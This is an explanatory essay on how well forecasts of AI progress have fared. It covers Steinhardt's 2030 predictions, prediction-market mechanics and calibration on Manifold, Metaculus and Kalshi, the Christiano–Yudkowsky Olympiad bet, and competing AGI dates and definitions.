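The speed forecast looks accurate, but output speed alone doesn't show how quickly a model completes a task. Steinhardt took human thought to run at 380 words a minute, so five times that speed is 1,900 words a minute, or about 42 tokens a second. Many commercial models were already writing at least 50 tokens a second in 2025. But a reasoning model can produce words quickly and still take a long time to answer. Steinhardt also noted that one word from a language model accomplishes less than one word from a person.

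The figure of 1.8 million years is based on the fact that a company needs a huge number of chips to train a model and can then use them to run copies of it. The computing power that trained GPT-3 could have run it for about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's rate for a human, that is about 3,400 years of work.

He expected training runs in 2030 to use roughly 33,000 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. Developers would use some of it to make the model larger, which also makes each copy more expensive to run, so the amount of work grows only with the square root of the computing power. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have been for its training budget. Correcting for that gives

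$$3{,}400 \times 4 \times \sqrt{33{,}000} \approx 2.5 \text{ million years.}$$

Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million years of work because developers might run short of training text, and gave a range of 0.4 to 10 million. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours together did about 100 years of work, if each worked at human speed. That is a tiny fraction of Steinhardt's figure, but it covers only one short project.

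On autonomy, Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that a model could work for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or redirect it. The research group METR measures something similar called a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of Todd's panel expected the horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. In October, Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on course.

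If the horizon grew from three hours in April to six in December, it would have doubled in eight months. At that rate it would reach three eight-hour working days in about April 2028, which would make Steinhardt's guess too cautious. Forecasters have recently erred on the side of caution. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the horizon at 50% reliability already looked too low by early March.

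Recent progress in software helps his 40% forecast for the model Ferrari the least. He expected, correctly so far, that machines would master physical tasks more slowly than digital ones, because data from the physical world is expensive to collect and people are better adapted to physical work.

### Five theorems from a journal

Steinhardt's most precise forecast was that AI would beat the mathematicians of the University of California, San Diego, on five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. Doubting this was still reasonable in January 2026, when the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were about at "the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

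In February, a group of mathematicians set up a test much like Steinhardt's, called First Proof. It consisted of ten research questions that they had solved but not published (Kolda, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*). Entrants had a week to get answers from their AI models (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

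That conclusion was soon out of date. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that by August Litt had conceded a bet he made in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check.

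Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper almost unreadable without help from an AI. Hardly anybody had understood any of the proofs when Aaronson wrote, but Steinhardt's forecast only requires the model to prove theorems, not to explain them well.

These results do not settle Steinhardt's forecast, which depends on the share of randomly chosen theorems that a model can prove. OpenAI published a list of problems its models had solved, which doesn't give a success rate. Still, a typical theorem in a combinatorics journal is much easier to prove than a conjecture that has defeated specialists for decades, so a model that can prove such a conjecture should be able to prove many typical theorems.

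The professors are also easier to beat than they sound, because most mathematicians in any large department work on something other than combinatorics and might well prove none of the five theorems in the time they were willing to spend. If the median professor proved none, the model would need to prove only one to win, provided it was fast enough. A bigger problem is that the journal's papers are free online, so the proofs may have been in a model's training data. A fair test would need theorems published after the model's training ended, or unpublished ones like those in First Proof.

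Steinhardt was much closer than most of his colleagues. Todd reports that in the next round of the AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, the median date for solving a famous open problem moved from 2050 to about 2054. But Steinhardt's 50% forecast for the theorems can't score better than a coin flip. He was bolder in the main text, where he wrote that he expected the 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems.

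## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

The tournament's participants could not revise their forecasts after it ended. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms usually keep a question open until its deadline passes or its outcome is known, and almost anyone can join.

### How a price becomes a probability

People on a prediction market trade contracts that pay out only if a particular event happens. In the spring of 2025 the American exchange Kalshi offered one on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* gave a price of 30 cents for a contract that would pay $1. A buyer who believes that gold has probability $p$ expects an average gain, in dollars per contract, of

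$$p - 0.30$$

Someone who thinks gold is 40% likely should therefore buy, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely should bet against it. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. Traders with more money or more confidence move the price further, so it isn't exactly the average opinion.

Kalshi matches buyers with sellers. On Manifold, where users write the questions and trade in a play currency called mana, a program is always ready to trade with them. In a simplified version of its rule, the program holds $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares, keeps $y \times n$ constant, and sets the probability at

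$$\frac{n}{y+n}$$

One person can move a small market a long way. Suppose the program that runs a market holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, which gives a probability of 50%. When a trader spends 50 mana on "yes", the program converts the mana into 50 shares of each kind, so it has 150 of each. It then gives the trader "yes" shares until the number of "yes" shares multiplied by the number of "no" shares is back at 10,000. The trader gets 83.3 shares, the program keeps 66.7 "yes" shares, and the probability rises to 69%. If the program had started with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same purchase would have raised the probability only to 52%.

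Prices can respond to news within hours. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a column on Scott Alexander's blog, describes a Manifold forecast that dropped when Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". Sometimes a trader knows the news before it is public. On 20 May 2023, a Manifold user opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The user already knew one was coming, and it came out ten days later.

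Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than trade. The site's "Community Prediction" is the median of these forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. If five equally weighted forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the Community Prediction is 30%. Metaculus also calculates a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records and then moves the result away from 50%. This last step, called extremising, is used because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If several of them independently arrive at 70%, their combined evidence may justify 80%. One well-informed person barely moves a median, whereas on a market that person can keep buying until the price reflects what they know.

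### Long waits, thin trading and loose wording

Traders correct a bad price only if it is worth their while. In February 2022, Manifold opened a market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the bet was a bargain but complained, in a comment on Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that it would mostly lock up their money.

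A simple calculation supports the complaint. Suppose a trader believed the true chance was 8% when the market price was 40%. A "no" share would cost 60 mana and have a 92% chance of paying 100, for an expected gain of 53%. Spread over the wait of almost four years, that is about 12% a year. A badly priced question that resolves next month offers a far higher annual return. Manifold's staff were considering interest-free loans and other remedies, but the problem applies to any market on distant events.

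Two of Manifold's own markets differed for the same reason. In 2023 a commenter on Manifold's *What will be the first year that an AI gets gold* pointed out that its prices implied a 26% chance of gold by the end of 2025, while the main market stood at 38%, although both used the same conditions. A trader could have bought "yes" on the first for 26 mana and "no" on the second for 62, and collected 100 whatever happened. The return would have been a riskless 14%, but it would have taken two years or more, and in such a small market the purchases themselves would soon have closed the gap. Another comment from about the same time gives the two figures as 24% and 31%.

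Wording caused the largest disagreement. In spring 2025, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets put gold at 30% while Manifold had it at 70%. Another user guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source AI, which was nearly right. Kalshi relied on two outside bodies to verify the result. One was the trading firm XTX Markets, which pays the grand prize in its own competition only for a "publicly-shared AI model", according to its *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*.

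That July, Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with unreleased models. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records trades on Polymarket, another real-money exchange, where 929 people had traded about $1 million on a contract that depended on the same outside prizes. The last trades valued "no" at 99.9 cents because traders were pricing the contract's detailed terms rather than the broader question its title suggested. Prices of 30% and 70% could both have been reasonable for contracts with different terms.

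### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In March 2023 the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris Leong, 2023) drew attention to how soon Metaculus users now expected AGI. A reader objected in the comments that such forecasts were no "more reliable than chance" and that people shouldn't defer to them.

Data in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) supported the objection. The community's Brier score was 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo called the AI forecasts close to random. In the discussion under Leong's post, he added scores by how far ahead people were forecasting. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.254 on AI questions, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, but only 13 questions had been open that long.

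Grilo's post also reported that the Metaculus Prediction, which weights users by their records, scored 0.168 in the same category. Someone who knew in advance that 36.5% of those questions would resolve "yes", and forecast 36.5% every time, would have scored 0.232, which is slightly better than the median but much worse than the Metaculus Prediction.

Metaculus published its own analysis soon afterwards, objecting that the 0.237 figure came from a small subset of the AI questions. The analysis covered four of the site's categories instead of one, for a total of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a number or a date as the answer.

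| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The community's penalty was 17% below the baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% below it on numerical ones. The second figure overstates the forecasters' skill because its baseline spreads probability evenly over the whole range a question allows. For a question about a benchmark score, for example, that range usually includes many values that nobody takes seriously.

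The researchers also simulated the 64 questions assuming the community was perfectly calibrated. In almost a quarter of the simulations, luck alone gave it a score worse than 0.207. This is a fair defence against the charge that the community did badly, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to show that it did well. The researchers did not claim that it was perfectly calibrated.

Weighting and extremising improved forecasts on yes-or-no questions but slightly worsened them on numerical ones. One of the researchers explained in the comments that the community had already been overconfident on its worst numerical forecasts, and extremising made this worse. The harm is more visible in the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily.

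Grilo then tested Metaculus against a forecaster who knows nothing except how earlier questions turned out. If $s$ of the first $n$ questions in a category resolved "yes", Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For example, after four "yes" results in ten questions, the rule gives 5/12, or 42%. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) found that the rule scored 0.248 on AI questions, practically no better than a coin flip. "Near chance" was therefore harsh but defensible for the community median in one category in March 2023, and plainly wrong for the weighted forecast.

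### Which kinds of progress the forecasters missed

A Brier score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much of AI or too little. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, checked for bias in either direction using numerical questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accuracy. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, Open Philanthropy looked at where the answer fell in the forecasters' probability distribution. If the forecasters had no bias, about half the answers should fall above their medians.

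Across all 69 questions, the answers were spread as evenly as they should have been, but errors in opposite directions offset each other. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be due to chance.

This resembles the results of the tournament, where people underestimated language model benchmarks and overestimated hydrogen. AI may have improved faster than expected while its effects on the world lagged behind. Open Philanthropy was rightly wary of that interpretation. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on the timing of conference deadlines.

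The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. The comparison with the site's average is somewhat unfair because many of these questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on Metaculus. Within the set, however, forecasts did not score worse on questions that closed earlier or had fewer forecasters.

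When the forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far off, with the true value falling below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. Most of these questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the balance of errors might differ for questions set later.

### Scott Alexander's contest

The fairest comparison of forecasting methods from 2023 tested them all on the same questions. In December 2022, Alexander announced a contest with 50 questions about the coming year in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*. In Blind Mode, people could spend at most five minutes on each question and could not look at markets. In Full Mode, they could use anything, including the anonymous Blind Mode answers. About 3,300 people entered Blind Mode and 460 entered Full Mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports how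 individuals, crowds and websites would have ranked among the entrants.

| Forecaster or method | Percentile among entrants |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (of 56) | 70th |
| Top 2022 entrants who entered again (5 people) | 88th |
| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | Between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |
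| Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute | Above 99.9th |

Only about 20 entrants beat Metaculus, and most of them were probably lucky, because the previous year's best entrants fell to around the 88th percentile. Averaging forecasts made them much more accurate. The typical superforecaster ranked at the 70th percentile, but the average of all the superforecasters' answers ranked above the 95th.

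Manifold's markets had about 150 traders each on average, but Alexander found that the median forecast of 150 random entrants would have done better. He wondered whether the trading was "subtracting value" and asked somebody to check. An earlier comparison on questions that appeared on both sites also favoured Metaculus. But Metaculus had many more users at the time, and the analyst who made the comparison had not adjusted for that, so neither result proves that pooling forecasts beats trading.

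Markets were still useful as one input to a forecast. Karger started with Manifold's prices and the answers of superforecasters. He included only superforecasters whose forecasts for the stock market and Bitcoin were reasonable, since nobody should be nearly certain which way a price will go. He then adjusted the results where he strongly disagreed.

Alexander offered prizes only to the highest scorers, apart from one for a randomly chosen entrant. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 90% but says 99% will score worse on average but has a better chance of coming first.

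The other problem emerged after Alexander had named the winners, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* announced that the scoring rules were ambiguous and that a second reading produced different winners. Karger moved ahead of Douglas Campbell, who had the contest's highest score on the first reading, to take first place in Full Mode. In Blind Mode, first place went from a pseudonymous entrant to a software product manager called Adam, who had been eighth. Alexander didn't explain the ambiguity, but Adam had the best score among people who answered all 50 questions, so it may have concerned how to score skipped questions. The announcement gave no new percentiles for Metaculus or Manifold.

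The contest provides little evidence about AI predictions in particular, because only about five of its questions concerned AI. *ACX 2023 prediction contest*, an entrant's account, describes the questions as social, economic and political. The AI questions included whether a deepfake would cause serious harm and whether somebody would release a version of the image generator DALL-E for video. Even these were loosely worded. One commenter argued that the video question had already come true before the contest began, because Google had shown such a tool.

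The winning method failed badly on another of the AI questions. Alexander had bet that image generators would soon learn to arrange several objects exactly as described in a prompt, and the question was whether an outside judge would declare in 2023 that he had won. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%. The answer was no, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.81.

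### Manifold's record on 4,215 AI questions

In 2026, the blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* examined a much larger set of results from Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets. It compared prices with outcomes three days after a market opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it resolved. Prices were too high on average by about eight percentage points early on, six at the midpoint, and one near the end.

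New Year's resolutions explain part of this optimism. Over 6,000 of the markets were about resolutions for 2024, and people kept only 16% of them. Early prices in these markets were less accurate than the base rate.

To compare topics, the post used a skill score,

$$1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{b(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of markets on the topic that resolved "yes". A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than saying $b$ every time.

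| Topic | Markets | Resolved "yes" | Skill after 3 days | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Competition mathematics | 359 | 44% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 35% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

For AI, these figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08. The first matches the Metaculus Prediction's 0.182, but the two sites asked different questions over different periods, so the match is little evidence that they were equally accurate. Manifold's AI prices are informative, though less so than its prices on American politics, and its early prices on mathematics contain hardly any information.

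Markets that would last a year or more had almost no skill in their first few days, as one would expect from the problem of locked-up money. Accuracy improved as trading volume rose to about 10,000 mana, and most of the improvement came in the first 1,000.

These results are provisional. The analysis excluded markets that attracted fewer than three traders or lasted less than a week, but nobody looking at a new market knows whether it will meet those criteria. When a commenter pointed this out, the blogger agreed, found the problem hard to fix, and said he would withdraw the post until he had redone the work. The general pattern is probably sound, since prices would normally become more accurate as the answer came closer, but the exact figures could change.

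### Olympiad gold by 2025

Many of these forecasters and markets gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The best-known forecasts came from an argument between Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Christiano expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, and in late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would soon be settled.

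Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. After looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal, he put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem as number six, or number three if number three was combinatorics and number six was algebra.

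Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", but Christiano meant an AI built before the contest took place. Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems would count. The market's title said "by 2025" until July 2024, when its creator changed it to "by the end of 2025". The market would also resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success, and one trader complained that this tilted it towards "yes".

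Christiano eventually posted detailed rules on Manifold. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, spend at most 4.5 hours on each day's problems and submit one proof per problem. A company could not run a hundred systems and report only the best result. At the July 2025 contest, OpenAI's model earned 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement Willison quoted. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved "yes".

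The table shows the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome for the event "an AI reaches the gold standard by the end of 2025". The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament figures.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% | At most 0.71 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Manifold, after the early trade | February 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |
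| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold, main market | 2023 | 31–39% | 0.48–0.37 |
| Manifold, market on the year | 2023 | 24–26% | 0.58–0.55 |
| Metaculus, open-source AI only | Late 2024 | 25–50% | 0.56–0.25 |
| Manifold, main market | Spring 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Kalshi | Spring 2025 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Manifold, main market | Shortly before the result | 45% | 0.30 |

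The Metaculus figure is inferred. In late 2024, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* gave a 25% chance by March 2025 and a 50% chance by July 2026, so its probability for the end of 2025 was between the two. A later copy shows an earlier median, April 2026. Since any open-source winner would also be an AI winner, the same users must have thought gold by any AI at least as likely. Kalshi's price has a similar mismatch. It scores 0.49 against what happened in July, but would score 0.09 if the contract required a public model and resolved "no".

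By late 2024, forecasters also knew that DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. More information did not always improve forecasts, though. The main Manifold market fell from 82% in the spring of 2025 to 45% shortly before the result.

Timing can't explain why Manifold did so much better than the tournament, because its price was already 40% several months before the tournament began. This seems to favor markets, although the early price may have been right for poor reasons. Prices in new Manifold markets tend to be too high, and people who thought 40% was absurd had little incentive to tie up their money for four years to bet against it. If no AI had won gold, the same price would have been a good example of how long-dated markets go wrong.

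Scoring a single event always favours the forecaster who gave the actual outcome the highest probability. If no AI had reached gold, the superforecasters' squared gap would have been 0.0005, Christiano's 0.006 and Manifold's 0.16, and the ranking would have reversed. An 8% forecast has a better expected Brier score than a 40% forecast whenever the true chance is below 24%, the midpoint between them. Nobody can tell from one result whether the true chance in 2022 was 10%, in which case Christiano was nearly right and unlucky, or 60%.

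Luck clearly played a part in the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems Google's and OpenAI's models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Five was just enough for gold. If one more of the six problems had been that hard, the models would have missed gold, and all the "yes" forecasts would have looked wrong for at least a few months.

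The choice of question matters as much. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem was excellent, with a squared gap of only 0.0016, because neither company's model solved that problem in 2025. DeepMind's systems solved problem six in 2024, but his rule counted problem three as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem six was algebra, and they did not solve problem three. Averaging this forecast with his forecast for gold halves his squared gap, from 0.85 to 0.42.

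Christiano had worked out in advance how much the outcome should count. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that he had, which is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

of credit, enough for someone who had trusted the two men equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Had there been no gold, Christiano would have earned only $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about an eighth of a bit. He thought that even one bit might be too much, since neither of them had studied the question for long, and wished they had "a bigger portfolio of bets".

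## Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence

Around 2023, people's predicted dates for AGI ranged from that same year to centuries away. Some of the spread came from disagreement about how fast AI would improve, and much of the rest came from different definitions of AGI. Unlike an Olympiad medal, AGI has no marking scheme or official graders, so the table gives each forecaster's own test where there was one. The entries for Roko Mijic, Brian Chau, Ted Sanders and Robin Hanson come from *2023 in AI predictions*.

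| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date or probability | What would count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An r/singularity member | November 2022 | Within four years | No task that a person does better than a computer | Wrong |
| Another member | November 2022 | 2025–2027 | Not stated | Not yet due, hard to score |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023 | Two or three years | Like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Probably right |
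| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | Within five years | About as good as a normal person on many tests | Not yet due, looks right |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Nobody can find a mental task where it does worse than people | Not yet due |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | Digital intelligence overtakes ours | Not yet due |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 | Passes a demanding Turing test | Not yet due |
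| Roko Mijic | 2023 | About ten years | Outperforms people on all tasks | Not yet due |
| "titotal", a forum user | March 2023 | Not within ten years | Not stated | Not yet due, hard to score |
| Brian Chau | 2023 | Under 5% by 2043 | Not stated | Not yet due, hard to score |
| Ted Sanders | 2023 | Under 1% by 2043 | Nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less | Not yet due |
| Robin Hanson | 2023 | Centuries | Better than people at almost all tasks | Not yet due |

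### Forum users and executives

The r/singularity member in the first row could not imagine the singularity taking longer than four years. A sceptic replied that it seemed a little more likely to take over five. The four years ran out in November 2026. That month, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported a run of AI-assisted results, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It still concluded that "We are not yet in a post-human Singularity", because human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The prediction also fails the member's own test, since people can assemble any Lego set and robots can't.

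The optimist asked the sceptic a good question: what would have to happen before the sceptic thought the singularity was near? The sceptic never named anything.

Other members of the forum gave 2033, the 2030s or the end of the century. Several had changed their dates substantially in a short time. The member who expected AGI in 2025–2027 had believed at the start of 2022 that the singularity was 30 to 40 years away, and called the new dates "Probably way off".

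Amodei's date is almost as early, but it is for something much easier. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in two or three years a model could seem like "a generally well educated human" even after an hour of conversation. He added that such a model might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy much. By August 2026 the leading chatbots could discuss almost any subject for an hour at that level, though they still made some mistakes that an educated person would not. The prediction was probably right, but a firmer verdict isn't possible because he said only that it "could" happen and nobody had agreed on a test.

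Huang's forecast was also fairly safe. He told a New York Times conference that within five years AI would do about as well as a normal person on a wide range of tests. Eight months earlier, GPT-4 had beaten most people on a simulated bar exam. Hinton said in March 2023 that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. Until recently, he had thought it was 20 to 50 years away. In May he changed his forecast to "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", which is hard to get wrong because the range is so wide and has no probability attached.

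On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg proposed a more demanding test. People would try to come up with new mental tasks at which the machine does worse than humans, and if they couldn't find any with some effort, he would consider it AGI for all practical purposes. This avoids the usual problem with benchmarks, which is that developers can train for them. But the test has no fixed end, because it doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

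The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman avoided the term AGI and proposed a checkable test of whether an AI given $100,000 and three months could research a market, design a product, have it manufactured, and sell it. He thought it "quite likely" that within five years an AI could do most of this by itself. The forecast runs through the end of 2028.

### How much the definition matters

The 2022 tournament shows most clearly how definitions affect forecasts, because the organisers asked about several. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old video game quickly. In a questionnaire after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, defined as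 cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance to AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

Few of these people can have expected an AI that passed the first test to take over everybody's job soon afterwards. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since 78 superforecasters filled in the questionnaire and at most 34 had given a date for advanced AI. Experts showed the same pattern, with a median date of 2046 for advanced AI and a 25% chance of AGI by 2070. The AI Impacts survey showed a similar gap, with a date of 2047 for HLMI (pooled from two ways of asking the question) and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

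The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, which left the definition to him. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the median expert gave it 3%. The question will certainly get an answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI.

The forecasting team Samotsvety also used a Turing test, in which the AI competes against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the real people. The team told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

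Eight members of the forecasting team answered on or soon after 21 January 2023, before GPT-4. They put the chance of AGI by 2030 at between 20% and 40%, and the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060. The published figure of 2041 is the average of those years, raised by the two latest forecasts, and the median is 2038. The team's previous estimate was a 32% chance of AGI in the 20 years to late 2042. They attributed the change to spending more time on the arguments and trying out the newest systems. They also warned that their good record came mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

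### The two questions on Metaculus

The most widely quoted AGI dates of 2023 came from two questions on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier one three years before the excitement over ChatGPT. A single AI system has to meet four conditions, which a commenter under Leong's post quoted in full:

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
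|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019 | Widely accepted as met |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is | Met; GPT-4 fell just short in 2023, with 87.5% |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 reached the score in 2023, but outsiders can't check the training data |
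| Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted result |

In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted the first three as met and only the game as outstanding, according to Blockchain News.

The question can't resolve until the slowest condition is met. If $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the dates on which AI first meets each one, the answer $T$ satisfies

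$$T \ge \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

and progress on the other three makes no difference. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020. The player has to fetch keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring anything, which defeats a program that learns by trying random moves. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human score that year, but it needed billions of frames of play, and 100 hours contains only about 22 million. Since then researchers have largely moved on to other tests, and no company would earn much by mastering a game from 1984.

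*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent, argues that the "weak AGI" question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and remains open because of its video game requirement. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader staked 500 mana on "no" because of the game and the requirement for a single system.

The harder question is about a "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies its wording, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send pictures and sound. The other conditions are high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a scale-model Ferrari from the instructions. Steinhardt's 40% forecast for 2030 was about assembling the same model car.

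| Medians as of | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | Not available | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

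Between March 2023 and October 2026, the predicted date for the easier milestone moved more than two years later, while the date for the harder one moved more than two years earlier. The gap between them shrank from nearly eight years to about three. Forecasters probably became more optimistic about AI but less optimistic that anybody would bother with *Montezuma's Revenge*, since the same people are unlikely to have decided that AI was both slower and faster than they had thought. The easier milestone's median date was eleven months away, which is roughly what one would expect if AI could already learn the game and there were an even chance each year that somebody would prove it.

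Both questions were still open in October 2026, so the March 2023 median for weakly general AI was at least 1.4 years too early. In November 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark argued against calling AGI a "long-term" possibility, citing the fall in the Metaculus estimate from 20 years to three in 18 months. Those three years have also passed. He may have been right about AGI, but the estimate he cited depended partly on interest in an Atari game.

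### Judging a forecast before its date

A forecast for 2030 or 2043 already says something about 2026. Samotsvety reached a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, on average. If the year ends without it, that 10% is spent, and the rest has to be rescaled. The chance of AGI by year $b$, given that it has not arrived by year $a$, is

$$P(T \le b \mid T > a) = \frac{F(b) - F(a)}{1 - F(a)}$$

where $F$ is the original forecast. For 2030 this gives $(0.31 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10)$, or 23%. So if the forecasters had learned nothing since January 2023 except that AGI had not arrived, they should now be less confident about 2030 than they were then. They have of course learned a great deal else, and most of it points the other way.

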